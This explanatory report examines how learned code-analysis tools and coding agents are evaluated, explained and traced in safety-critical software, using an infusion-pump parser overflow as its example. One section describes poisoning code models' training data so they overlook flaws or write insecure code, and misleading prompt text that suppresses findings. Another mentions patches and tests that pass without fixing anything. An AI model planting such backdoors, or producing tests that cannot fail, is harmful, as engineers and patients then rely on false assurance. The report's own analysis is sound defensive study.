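# Explainability and Traceability of Deep-Learning Tools Used to Build Safety- and Security-Critical Software

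## What are learned analysis tools, and where do they enter critical software development?

A learned analysis tool is a software development tool whose judgements about software come from a trained neural network. Some are small classifiers that score one piece of code at a time, while others are large language model agents that open files, run programs and edit code over many steps. Engineers use them to find defects, review changes and write code, tests and proofs. A finding is a single output from the tool about a piece of software, such as "this function can overflow a buffer". A false alarm is a finding where there is no defect, and a missed defect is a defect for which the tool gives no finding.

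Both errors matter most in critical software. Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, like the program that controls the dose in an infusion pump. It is security-critical if its failure can give an attacker access or control, like the program that checks passwords on a company's remote-access server. The infusion pump's software is also security-critical if the pump is connected to a hospital network.

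Neural networks also run inside finished products, for instance to recognise pedestrians in images from a car's camera, but a learned analysis tool runs only on the engineers' computers. It can harm someone only through the code it writes, the findings engineers act on and the defects it misses.

### A message parser with one defect

Suppose an infusion pump receives drug names over the hospital network and shows them on its display. The first byte of each message gives the length of the name, and the name follows. The pump's message parser, the part of the program that takes incoming messages apart, contains this function in the programming language C:

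```c
void store_drug_name(const uint8_t *msg)
{
    uint8_t name[64];
    uint8_t len = msg[0];         /* length, chosen by the sender */
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);   /* copies len bytes into name */
    show_on_display(name, len);
}
```

The buffer `name` holds 64 bytes, but a one-byte length can be as high as 255, and C does not stop the copy at the end of the buffer. A 200-byte name therefore overwrites 136 bytes of neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The pump may crash during an infusion or carry on with corrupted data, and a sender who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to run instructions on it. Rejecting any length above 64 before the copy would fix the error, but no part of the pump's software does this. A learned analysis tool flags the function, and an engineer has to decide what to do about the finding.

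### The development steps

Most projects go through the steps below, though teams move back and forth between them.

| Step | What engineers do | Where learned tools work |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the software must do | Sorting requirements by type |
| Design | Divide the software into parts and settle how they connect | Little established use |
| Code | Write the source code | Completing, generating and editing code |
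| Review | Read a colleague's change before accepting it | Commenting on proposed changes |
| Test | Run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the requirements | Writing tests, searching for vulnerabilities |
| Release | Approve and deliver a version, then repair it as reports come in | Sorting bug reports, proposing repairs |

Research on explaining these tools covers some development steps more than others. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 108 papers covering 23 tasks. Of these papers, 19 were on predicting defects and 14 on detecting vulnerabilities, but two were on code review and only one was on requirements and design combined.

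According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is a test set for code-review agents, built from representative changes proposed on GitHub. In February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security for security teams with more bugs than they can repair (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*).

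### Three kinds of tool

A rule-based static analyser contains no neural network, and engineers relied on such analysers long before learned tools appeared. It checks source code against rules that people wrote, without running the code, and produces a list of warnings, each naming a rule and a line. One rule might require the program to compare any number from outside with the size of the destination before using it as the length of a copy. In the parser, the analyser follows `len` from the message to `memcpy`, finds no comparison and reports the line that calls `memcpy`. An engineer who doubts the warning can read the rule and retrace the path. But the analyser detects only what its rules describe, so it misses the same defect if a programmer copies the bytes with a hand-written loop that no rule covers.

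A neural classifier usually takes the text of a single function and returns a score, such as 0.93, for "vulnerable". Its developers trained it on many functions labelled vulnerable or safe, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores matched the labels. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives CodeBERT as an example of a type of network suited to this work. The team using the classifier picks a threshold above which a score counts as a finding. A lower threshold means fewer missed defects but more false alarms.

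No one wrote the classifier's rules, so it may have learned to detect the missing comparison or merely the word `memcpy`, which is common in vulnerable code. Either pattern would lead it to flag the parser function, but only a classifier that had learned the first would stop flagging the function after the repair. A classifier that receives only one function also cannot account for a length check elsewhere in the program. If it gives one score for the whole function, the engineer still has to find the faulty line. Identifying the lines or statements responsible is called localisation, and it requires a further method or a different model. Cao and colleagues observe that a label without an explanation is often not good enough for developers.

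A language-model agent receives all of a project's files (its repository), an instruction in ordinary language, and permission to use certain tools. The model produces text that includes commands. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats. Given the pump's repository, an agent could search for every place that calls `store_drug_name`, find no length check, build the parser, send it a 200-byte name and record the crash. Its output might be a written report, a new test and a changed line of code. The report will normally include a fluent explanation of the finding, but the model generated that explanation too, and it may not match what led to the finding.

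Lin and colleagues describe an agent's configuration by the task, the context supplied, the model, the tools and permissions, the checks on the output, the budget for retries and the amount of human help. A change in any of these can change the result, so the model's name is not enough to identify an agent. They also separate four levels of authority. At the first, an agent only reads and explains code. At the second, it proposes a repair without running anything. At the third, it edits and runs code in an isolated environment, and at the fourth, it can alter shared repositories, passwords or deployed software. Letting an agent release a new version of the pump's software requires evidence beyond what justifies letting it read the code.

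### What code agents can do at the end of 2026

Agents now complete long programming tasks that they could not complete a few years ago. SWE-bench tests whether a system can resolve real problem reports from GitHub projects by changing the code. Lin and colleagues cite a success rate of 1.96% for the strongest system in the original study and 78.4% for a later agent. They caution that the test variants, tools and checking procedures also changed, so the figures show rapid progress but do not measure it precisely.

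METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original results, the leading models' time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. It reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has improved their coding because a computer can check many solutions automatically.

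A 50% success rate is a low standard for software that controls a pump. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports time horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%, because measuring those would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but the horizons that makers of critical software would most want to know remain unmeasured. Models also perform worse on work that has no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

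Finding vulnerabilities is among the agents' strongest uses. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes results from an open-source agent that developers can run on their own apps. Microsoft's MDASH uses teams of agents to look for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). In a pilot on six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

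That reduction required human work. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out repairs. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November the projects' maintainers had repaired 55 of the reported vulnerabilities and shipped 14 of the repairs in official releases. Duplicates account for part of the drop from thousands to 99, so the drop is not a false-alarm rate, but it does show how much sorting the model's output needed before it was worth reporting to maintainers.

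Repair is harder to judge. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two models from mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, repaired six complex vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Some failed repairs fixed only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. Wheeler's guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, which the Open Source Security Foundation announced in October (OpenSSF, 2026), gives a success rate of 26.0% for repairs that had to change several parts of the code.

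Wheeler also reports a rebuttal from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose review found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong repair or forbade testing, and that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the study. The two percentages come from different tests. In the pump, a patch that rejected names longer than 100 bytes would block the 200-byte message but still let a 65-byte name overflow the buffer. That patch would count as a success in the rebuttal's figure but a failure in the original one. Both models also have successors.

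Agents can sometimes supply stronger evidence than a test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced computer-checkable proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Explainability, transparency and traceability

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for artificial intelligence vocabulary, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. It defines transparency as the property that relevant stakeholders can obtain appropriate information about the system's internal processes. Clause 8.3 of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, repeats both definitions; its text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence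 — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

An explanation concerns a result and has to make sense to a person, while transparency concerns access to the system's workings. A supplier that publishes all its classifier's weights makes the classifier more transparent, but the pump engineer still cannot tell from millions of numbers why the parser function scored 0.93. A closed commercial agent with very little transparency may still explain its result by pointing to the `memcpy` line and stating that the sender controls `len`. TR 5469 notes that developers can often reach a desirable level of explainability without high transparency, and that too much information can confuse people or expose trade secrets.

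Clause 8.3 also warns that a system's explanation of its decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drove the model's output, regardless of how plausible it sounds. The agent's sentence about `len` may be true of the code and still be unfaithful if something else drove the output.

Traceability, an older idea in safety engineering, means recording how the items of a project connect so that anyone can follow the connections in both directions. Each recorded connection is a trace link. For the pump, one requirement might be that the software shall reject drug names longer than 64 bytes. One link connects that requirement to the function `store_drug_name`, and another connects it to a test that sends a 65-byte name. By following the links, an assessor can find a function that lacks the check or a requirement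 that lacks a test. A learned tool adds more items to connect: each finding, the lines of code it concerns and the model that produced it. Safety standards have a separate process, called tool qualification, for establishing that a project may rely on the tool, so these records alone are not enough.

Tracing also has a looser meaning. According to TR 5469, an engineer can trace through the code of ordinary software to determine how and why it made a decision. This works for the static analyser, but a neural network has no comparable path of readable steps from its input to its score.

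### The 2019 workshop

Calls to explain learned development tools predate today's agents. In November 2019, the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop in San Diego for about 30 invited researchers from universities and industry. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) reports the results and describes two ways the fields meet. Deep learning for software engineering, which includes learned analysis tools, uses neural networks to help with ordinary development work. Software engineering for deep learning develops methods for building systems that depend on neural networks.

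The participants wanted methods to explain neural networks' predictions. Engineers who build a network need some insight into its predictions to understand how it fails, and developers who use a learned tool may find its output hard to interpret in practice. Devanbu and colleagues named testing and code review among the promising uses of neural networks, but advised researchers to compare each network with a simpler method. They also noted that formal static analysis may be the better choice where a project needs guarantees about a program's behaviour.

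They also expected a network trained on bugs from public projects to do well on common bugs and worse on rare ones. If so, the network would be more likely to find the overflow in the pump's message parser, a very common type of defect, than a mistake specific to the pump's dosing logic.

The workshop report is more radical about traceability, calling for engineers to rethink it fundamentally for systems based on deep learning. Conventional projects have well-defined items to connect, such as requirements, code and tests. A neural network adds training examples and the internal representations it forms from them, and in 2020 researchers had yet to work out which links between these would be necessary. The report is discussing deep-learning systems in general, but these include learned analysis tools, so a link from the finding about `store_drug_name` to the faulty line covers only part of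 the finding's origin, which also includes the model and its training data.

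## Why do developers need to reason about how the tool behaves?

A learned analysis tool's errors can reach the finished pump in three ways. The tool can insert a defect into the code, it can miss an existing defect, or its clean result can lead the team to drop another check that would have found the defect.

### How a tool's error reaches the product

Any tool that writes or edits code can insert a defect. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares six language models on four safety-related programming tasks and catalogues their most frequent faults to help human reviewers. Repairs carry the same risk. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch is worse than none if it stops the supplied input from causing a crash but breaks part of a feature, because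 it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. Inserted code can at least be checked, since a colleague reviews the change and the project's tests run it.

A missed defect looks the same to the engineer as no defect. If the classifier scores `store_drug_name` at 0.31 and the threshold is 0.5, no warning appears. The defect stays hidden until the pump crashes, an attacker finds the overflow or another check catches it, which can take many years. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records. Among bugs whose age is known, severe ones at least ten years old, which years of review and testing had missed, turned up 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025.

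A dropped check is just as hard to notice. Suppose a second engineer reads every function that handles network messages and catches seven of every ten defects that the tool misses. After a year of clean results, the team limits this review to functions that the tool has flagged. The tool has not changed, but all ten of those defects now reach the product instead of three. The team's records will even look better than before, because they no longer include the defects that the engineer used to find.

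### What the error rates mean in a real codebase

Suppose the pump's software and its libraries contain 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. The classifier catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the tool's 585 findings are correct, a precision of about 15%. An engineer who spends half an hour on each finding will need nearly 300 hours and will dismiss about five of every six. Vulnerable functions are so rare that the 5% of sound functions the tool wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of vulnerable functions it correctly flags. This base-rate problem makes precision low even though the error rates seem good.

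Common performance scores can hide how many of a tool's alarms are false. The classifier's accuracy, the share of its judgements that are correct, is about 95%, but a tool that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Researchers often prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the tool catches. F1 depends heavily on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test. This classifier would score 0.92 on a test of 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions, with five false alarms, but it scores only 0.26 on the pump's 10,000 functions.

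Ding, Fu and colleagues proposed a measure closer to what a team needs in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). They set the threshold so that the tool flags at most 0.5% of sound functions, then count the share of vulnerable functions it misses. The five models they trained and tested on realistic data missed 89% to 92% of the vulnerable functions. In the pump's software, such a model would raise about 50 false alarms and find about 10 of the 100 vulnerable functions.

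### What a team can conclude about an unflagged function

In the worked example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged functions are vulnerable, or about one in 940. Before the scan, the chance that any given function was vulnerable was one in 100. The team can reasonably use the clean result as evidence when deciding which functions to read first, but cannot conclude from it that a particular unflagged function is sound.

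Even the figure of one in 940 assumes that the classifier's 90% recall holds for the pump's code and that its misses are random. If the classifier never recognises an overflow in a hand-written copy loop, a clean result on such a loop is no evidence that the defect is absent, and all ten missed functions may be of this kind. The team also cannot calculate the tool's recall on its own code, because it does not know how many of the functions are vulnerable. Lbath and colleagues rated tools by precision because people can check every reported finding, but nobody knows what a tool missed in real software. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) notes that developers can be certain a vulnerability is present if they have an input that triggers it, but in practice can never be certain that it is absent.

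An agent may also report nothing about a function because it never opened it. *Antaeus* (2026) compares a new detection method with general-purpose agents, which inspected only the functions they ranked as promising. When the researchers ran each search three times, the agents found a given confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of the runs on average. A clean report from a single run is therefore weaker evidence than a clean score from a classifier that has the same average recall but has processed every function.

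### High scores from the wrong cues

A tool can also score well without detecting vulnerabilities at all. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) studied LineVul, a leading classifier built on CodeBERT. Its developers had trained and tested it on BigVul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. BigVul records which lines each security fix changed, and the researchers treated these lines as vulnerable.

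They first reproduced LineVul's high F1 score of 0.92, with the tool flagging 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test data. They then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, to see which lines had pushed the classifier towards "vulnerable". Only 62% of the vulnerable lines had. In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one comment line had contributed, even though comments have no effect on what the program does.

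LineVul also appeared to rely on lines that handle memory or check input, which are common near vulnerabilities but were not themselves vulnerable. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often predictions rested on such biases, with 43% in the abstract and 38% in the results. The 38% is the share of vulnerable lines that did not contribute to the predictions, so neither figure reliably measures how often findings had the wrong basis.

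The researchers then removed all comments and added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as examples of sound code. They also dropped functions whose repair had changed only a comment, which reduced the number labelled vulnerable from 10,900 to 7,716. After retraining, LineVul's F1 rose to 0.96. The share of vulnerable lines that contributed also rose, but only to 68%.

They found a second limitation by examining the vulnerable functions that LineVul had missed. CodeBERT reads only the first 512 tokens of a function (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 69% of the vulnerable lines in BigVul lie beyond that point. Replacing CodeBERT with a model that could read 1,024 tokens raised recall on the original data from 88% to 93%.

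A score of 0.96 still does not show that LineVul detects vulnerabilities, because many of BigVul's labels are wrong. BigVul labels a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, even if the change only matched the function to the fix or tidied its layout. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable and found that only 39 were. A classifier that detected vulnerabilities correctly would disagree with many of the labels and score lower.

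To test how well a classifier could do without seeing the code, Risse and colleagues also trained a simple model on only the number of times each word appears in a function. Training took half an hour on a laptop. The model reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published classifier, and 0.62 on Devign, another popular dataset, compared with 0.68. It did poorly on a third dataset, DiverseVul, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.48. The experiment does not prove that published classifiers rely on word counts, but it shows that a high score on BigVul or Devign is not evidence that they do anything better.

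A single function may not contain enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 vulnerable functions across the three datasets, and in every case an expert needed to know something outside the function, such as what its callers pass to it. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could invent a program in which the function would be vulnerable. The pump's `store_drug_name` would likewise be harmless if every caller rejected names longer than 64 bytes. Yet in 88% of the 81 research papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed, the model classified one function at a time.

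### Better tests and newer models

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called PrimeVul to remove some of these flaws. They labelled a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed that function alone, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They removed duplicates, because in one older dataset 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. They also tested models only on code newer than the training code. StarCoder2, with 7 billion weights, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised the score to only 18.05%. The lost shortcuts do not account for the whole drop, because vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, and that alone lowers F1.

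PrimeVul's paired test avoids that complication. It gives the model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text, and counts the pair as correct only if the model flags the first and clears the second. Random guessing got 22.7% of pairs right, StarCoder2 got 2.3%, and GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.94%. A model can score below guessing because it fails every pair in which it gives both versions the same answer. GPT-4 flagged both versions in 54% of pairs.

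Later results on this test are still low. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports paired scores of 3.67% to 10.57% for the existing methods it compares with its own. The best model in *MiST* (2026), which had 32 billion weights and extra training on security material, reached 21.3%.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and sound functions, changing only a sentence in the instructions. When that sentence said an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable instead of safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, but also 32 points more of the sound ones. GPT 5.2 flagged 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points fewer of the sound ones. The sentence changed how readily the models flagged code without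 making them better at telling the two versions apart. In the experiments that varied the stated author of the code, precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 that random flagging would give, since half the functions were vulnerable. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

Agents with access to a whole repository can look up the context that a single function lacks, but they do not always succeed. *VulnGym* (2026) tests three models, each in three agent harnesses, on hard cases where the agents may only read files. No combination scored above 23% on any end-to-end detection measure. On one of these measures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.68% in one harness and 22.58% in another.

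Newer models also have a shortcut that LineVul did not. Their training data includes public descriptions and fixes of known vulnerabilities. *VulContextBench* (2026) points out that a model can therefore give the right verdict on a known vulnerability without analyzing the code.

Searches for new vulnerabilities in real software give very different results. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 assessed findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, some of them in code that experts had examined for years. The model could not have found new vulnerabilities by remembering published ones. But results vary widely between projects. Only about 5% of the reports to the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 were valid, compared with 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. By 2026, curl's maintainer was describing many high-quality reports.

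The near-random precision on PrimeVul and the 90.6% come from different tasks. In the PrimeVul experiments, a model had to judge every function from its text alone. An agent working on real software chooses what to report, can follow data through the whole program and can try to trigger a suspected defect before reporting it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found high false-alarm rates when eight models judged source code, and concludes that confirmation by a deterministic program is necessary to control them. Such confirmation can raise precision far above the 15% in the worked example, but it doesn't reveal the missed defects.

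### Attackers and poisoned training data

Safety engineers can usually treat a coding error as an accident. A programmer who forgets a length check is not trying to evade the tool, so the tool's performance on past mistakes is some guide to how it will handle the next one. In security, someone may write the flaw on purpose. An attacker who can run the same tool can keep changing the code until the tool stops flagging it, so the tool's measured miss rate no longer applies. Shahriar and colleagues showed that misleading information around the code can also suppress most of a tool's correct findings.

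An attacker may also poison the tool's training data before anyone installs it. Developers train code models on large amounts of public code, to which almost anyone can contribute. An attacker can plant examples there to make the model overlook a certain pattern or write insecure code in certain situations. The model may behave normally otherwise, in which case tests on ordinary code will not reveal the problem. Shahriar and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used poisoned data to make models produce vulnerable code.

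### When one model checks another

Many teams now have one model write code and another review it. How much protection the second model adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 vulnerable functions. If their misses are unrelated, only about one function will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, they will miss the same ten, and the second review will catch nothing new.

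Models that write and review code can share a blind spot. If a model leaves out a length check because similar code in its training data usually has none, it may find nothing wrong when it reviews the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to fail together, particularly if the reviewer has no specification to check the code against. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for it. That study finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

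*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tests the simplest case, a model reviewing its own work. The models modernised old code and then judged whether it still behaved as before. In 262 cases it did not, and the models approved their own faulty code in 83 of these (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. How often a model made errors did not predict how well it caught them.

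In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had generated. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. This small, single-author study is clearer evidence for using a capable second model than for using a different one.

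Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a larger experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a classic 1986 study in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch decision program, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. This time coding agents wrote the program in three languages, and they ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

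Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. A team can therefore gain a lot from a second or third model, but it cannot calculate how much by multiplying the models' separate error rates.

### Is good measured performance enough?

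There is a serious argument that developers do not need to reason about how a tool behaves. Few engineers could explain how their compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, optimises a loop. They rely on it because it has worked on enormous amounts of code. By this argument, they should also rely on a learned tool that performs well in tests, and only the people who build the tool need to understand how it reaches its results.

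The argument holds when the team uses the tool only to add findings, confirms each one and keeps all its other checks. A maintainer who can reproduce a crash does not need to know why the agent looked in that file. Precision determines how much time the team wastes on false findings, and the team can measure it from its own results. Measured performance is also enough for tasks such as sorting bug reports, if mistakes do little harm and someone soon notices them.

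The comparison with compilers is much weaker when developers accept a tool's clean result in place of a check. A published language standard defines what a compiled program must do, so engineers can tell when the compiler is wrong. The same compiler version with the same settings normally gives the same output for the same source code, and the project's tests then run that output. Vulnerable code has no equally complete written definition. An agent may miss a defect in one run that it found in another, and no later step automatically exposes the defects it misses.

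In principle, measurement could justify relying on clean results too. The team would need a large test set that resembled its own code and contained known defects, a tool configuration that didn't change, and no attacker adapting to the tool. Other safety fields have studied the statistics of how large such a test set must be. Lin and colleagues rank evidence in four levels: demonstrations, controlled benchmarks, tests on real repositories with running code, and records of long-term use. Most published scores for classifiers come from controlled benchmarks, which support only comparisons under their own conditions.

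Without such measurements, the pump's engineers have to predict how the tool will behave on code it hasn't been tested on. LineVul's F1 of 0.92 would not help them do that. If they knew that it responds to comments and truncates its input to 512 tokens, they would know not to rely on it for sparsely commented code or long functions.

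## What would it take to trace a prediction to the code and to the model behind it?

Safety engineers already trace ordinary software through a chain of links that starts with a hazard. For the infusion pump, hazard HAZ-3 might be a software crash that stops the pump during an infusion. The 64-byte limit on drug names, which the project might number REQ-17, helps control this hazard. The design assigns REQ-17 to the message parser, and links from REQ-17 to `store_drug_name` and to a test complete the chain.

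According to Aravantinos and Diehl's *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the usual trace link from code to a requirement is the requirement's number in a comment above a function. Engineers generally write these comments by hand. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers first refine each broad requirement into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

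### What an auditor does with the links

An auditor follows the links in both directions. Following them forward from HAZ-3 can reveal the missing length check or an untested requirement. Working backward from the code, the auditor may find a function that isn't linked to any requirement, which could be unnecessary or add unwanted behaviour. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a link is not itself a justification, but having to write one makes engineers think about the justification.

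The links also show what a change will affect. If a hospital wants the pump to accept 80-byte names, engineers can follow the links from REQ-17 to the code and tests they must revisit. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* that two safety standards require this kind of impact analysis: IEC 61508, which covers many industries, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles.

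There is some evidence that trace links help developers too. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, the 2017 workshop proceedings edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on other people's projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

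Traceability links can be complete even when the items they connect are worthless. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation for the tool vendor Astra Labs, Seres (2025) describes a language model that writes a test for a temperature conversion function, but the test gets its expected answer by calling that same function. The test can never fail, yet a reviewer who checked only that the requirement was linked to a test would accept it.

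### The links that a neural network breaks

When a static analyser reports the `memcpy` line, its warning links to a written rule, which can link to the project's coding standard. A classifier's score of 0.93 still links to `store_drug_name`, and through that function to REQ-17, but there is no written rule behind the score to link to.

Clean results are even harder to trace because there is no finding to link to the code or the model. A team can at least record which functions the tool processed. This record matters most for agents, which may never open the relevant file.

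Aravantinos and Diehl worked out which parts of a neural network could replace the conventional items. They wrote about networks inside products, such as a car's pedestrian detector.

| Conventional item | Neural-network replacement |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code that runs the network, and its weights |
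| High-level tests | Validation and test data |
| Low-level tests | None |

The learning configuration includes everything else that affects training, even the random seed and the software and hardware versions. A neural network has no low-level requirements, because engineers use one when they cannot break a task into steps precise enough to program. Engineers also interpret test results differently, because they do not expect a network to pass every test.

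Linking a broad requirement to the training data is difficult because the requirement usually applies to every example equally. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose a domain coverage model, which divides the subject into categories and links each training example to one of them. If the pump's team trained its own classifier to flag unsafe copies, the categories might include `memcpy` calls with a length taken from a message, hand-written copy loops, and copies whose length the caller has already checked. If a category had almost no examples, the team would know that the classifier was likely to misjudge copies of that kind.

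They argue that links from the weights to the data would not help a reviewer, because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each new version of the network would link to the previous version and to both versions' scores on an agreed measure, so a reviewer could check that every change was an improvement.

The scheme has weaknesses. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could deliver only the last version and pretend that it was the first attempt. A safety conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer objected that the coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. That objection also applies to development tools, because a classifier trained on hundreds of hand-written loops can still learn to recognise their comments rather than the loops themselves.

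The pump's team can build most of these links only for a network it trains itself. With a commercial agent, the supplier holds the training data and the learning configuration. The team can still trace its own decisions by linking each new prompt or harness setting to the previous one and to the results of both on a fixed set of known defects.

### Where the trace could end

In the same 2017 proceedings, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán ask where a trace from a safety requirement should end when it reaches a neural network in a self-driving car. They propose three possible end points for further research.

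A safety cage is conventional software that surrounds the network and limits what its output can do. For a coding agent, the cage could consist of the compiler, the project's tests and a rule that no change enters the product without an engineer's approval. An auditor can inspect all of these today. But a cage acts only on output, so it does nothing about a defect the tool misses.

A trace could also end in a model of the network that people can read, such as a short decision tree trained to imitate the classifier's scores. The auditor might then find a branch for copies with no earlier length comparison. The tree only approximates the classifier, however, and may give the same score for a different reason. No readable model covers everything that a large language model does.

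The third end point is the set of training examples. An auditor would see which functions in that set led the classifier to flag the parser, but not what the classifier learned from them.

### A complete record for the parser

Suppose an agent reports the overflow in `store_drug_name`. A complete record of the finding could look like this:

| Link | Entry | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Code version and lines | Commit `9f3c1e2`, file `msg_parser.c`, line 45 | Yes, automatically |
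| Program path | Message arrives (`net.c`, line 88); `len` takes its first byte (`msg_parser.c`, line 44); `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into a 64-byte buffer (line 45) | Usually, with static analysis or a debugger |
| Weakness class | CWE-120, copying without checking the size of the input | Yes, with a quick human check |
| Requirement and hazard | REQ-17, HAZ-3 | Yes, if the project already keeps trace links |
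| Model and settings | Exact model and harness versions, temperature 0.7, permitted tools, run 2 of 3, 3 December 2026 | Mostly; suppliers may not reveal every setting |
| Prompt and context | Stored copy of the instructions, files opened, commands and their results | Yes, if the harness keeps a log |
| Training data | Unknown; the supplier does not disclose it | Not for most commercial models |
| Reviewer's decision | Confirmed by A. Silva, 4 December 2026; a 200-byte name crashed the test build; repaired in commit `c47a90b`; TEST-52 added | Yes, for the engineer's time |

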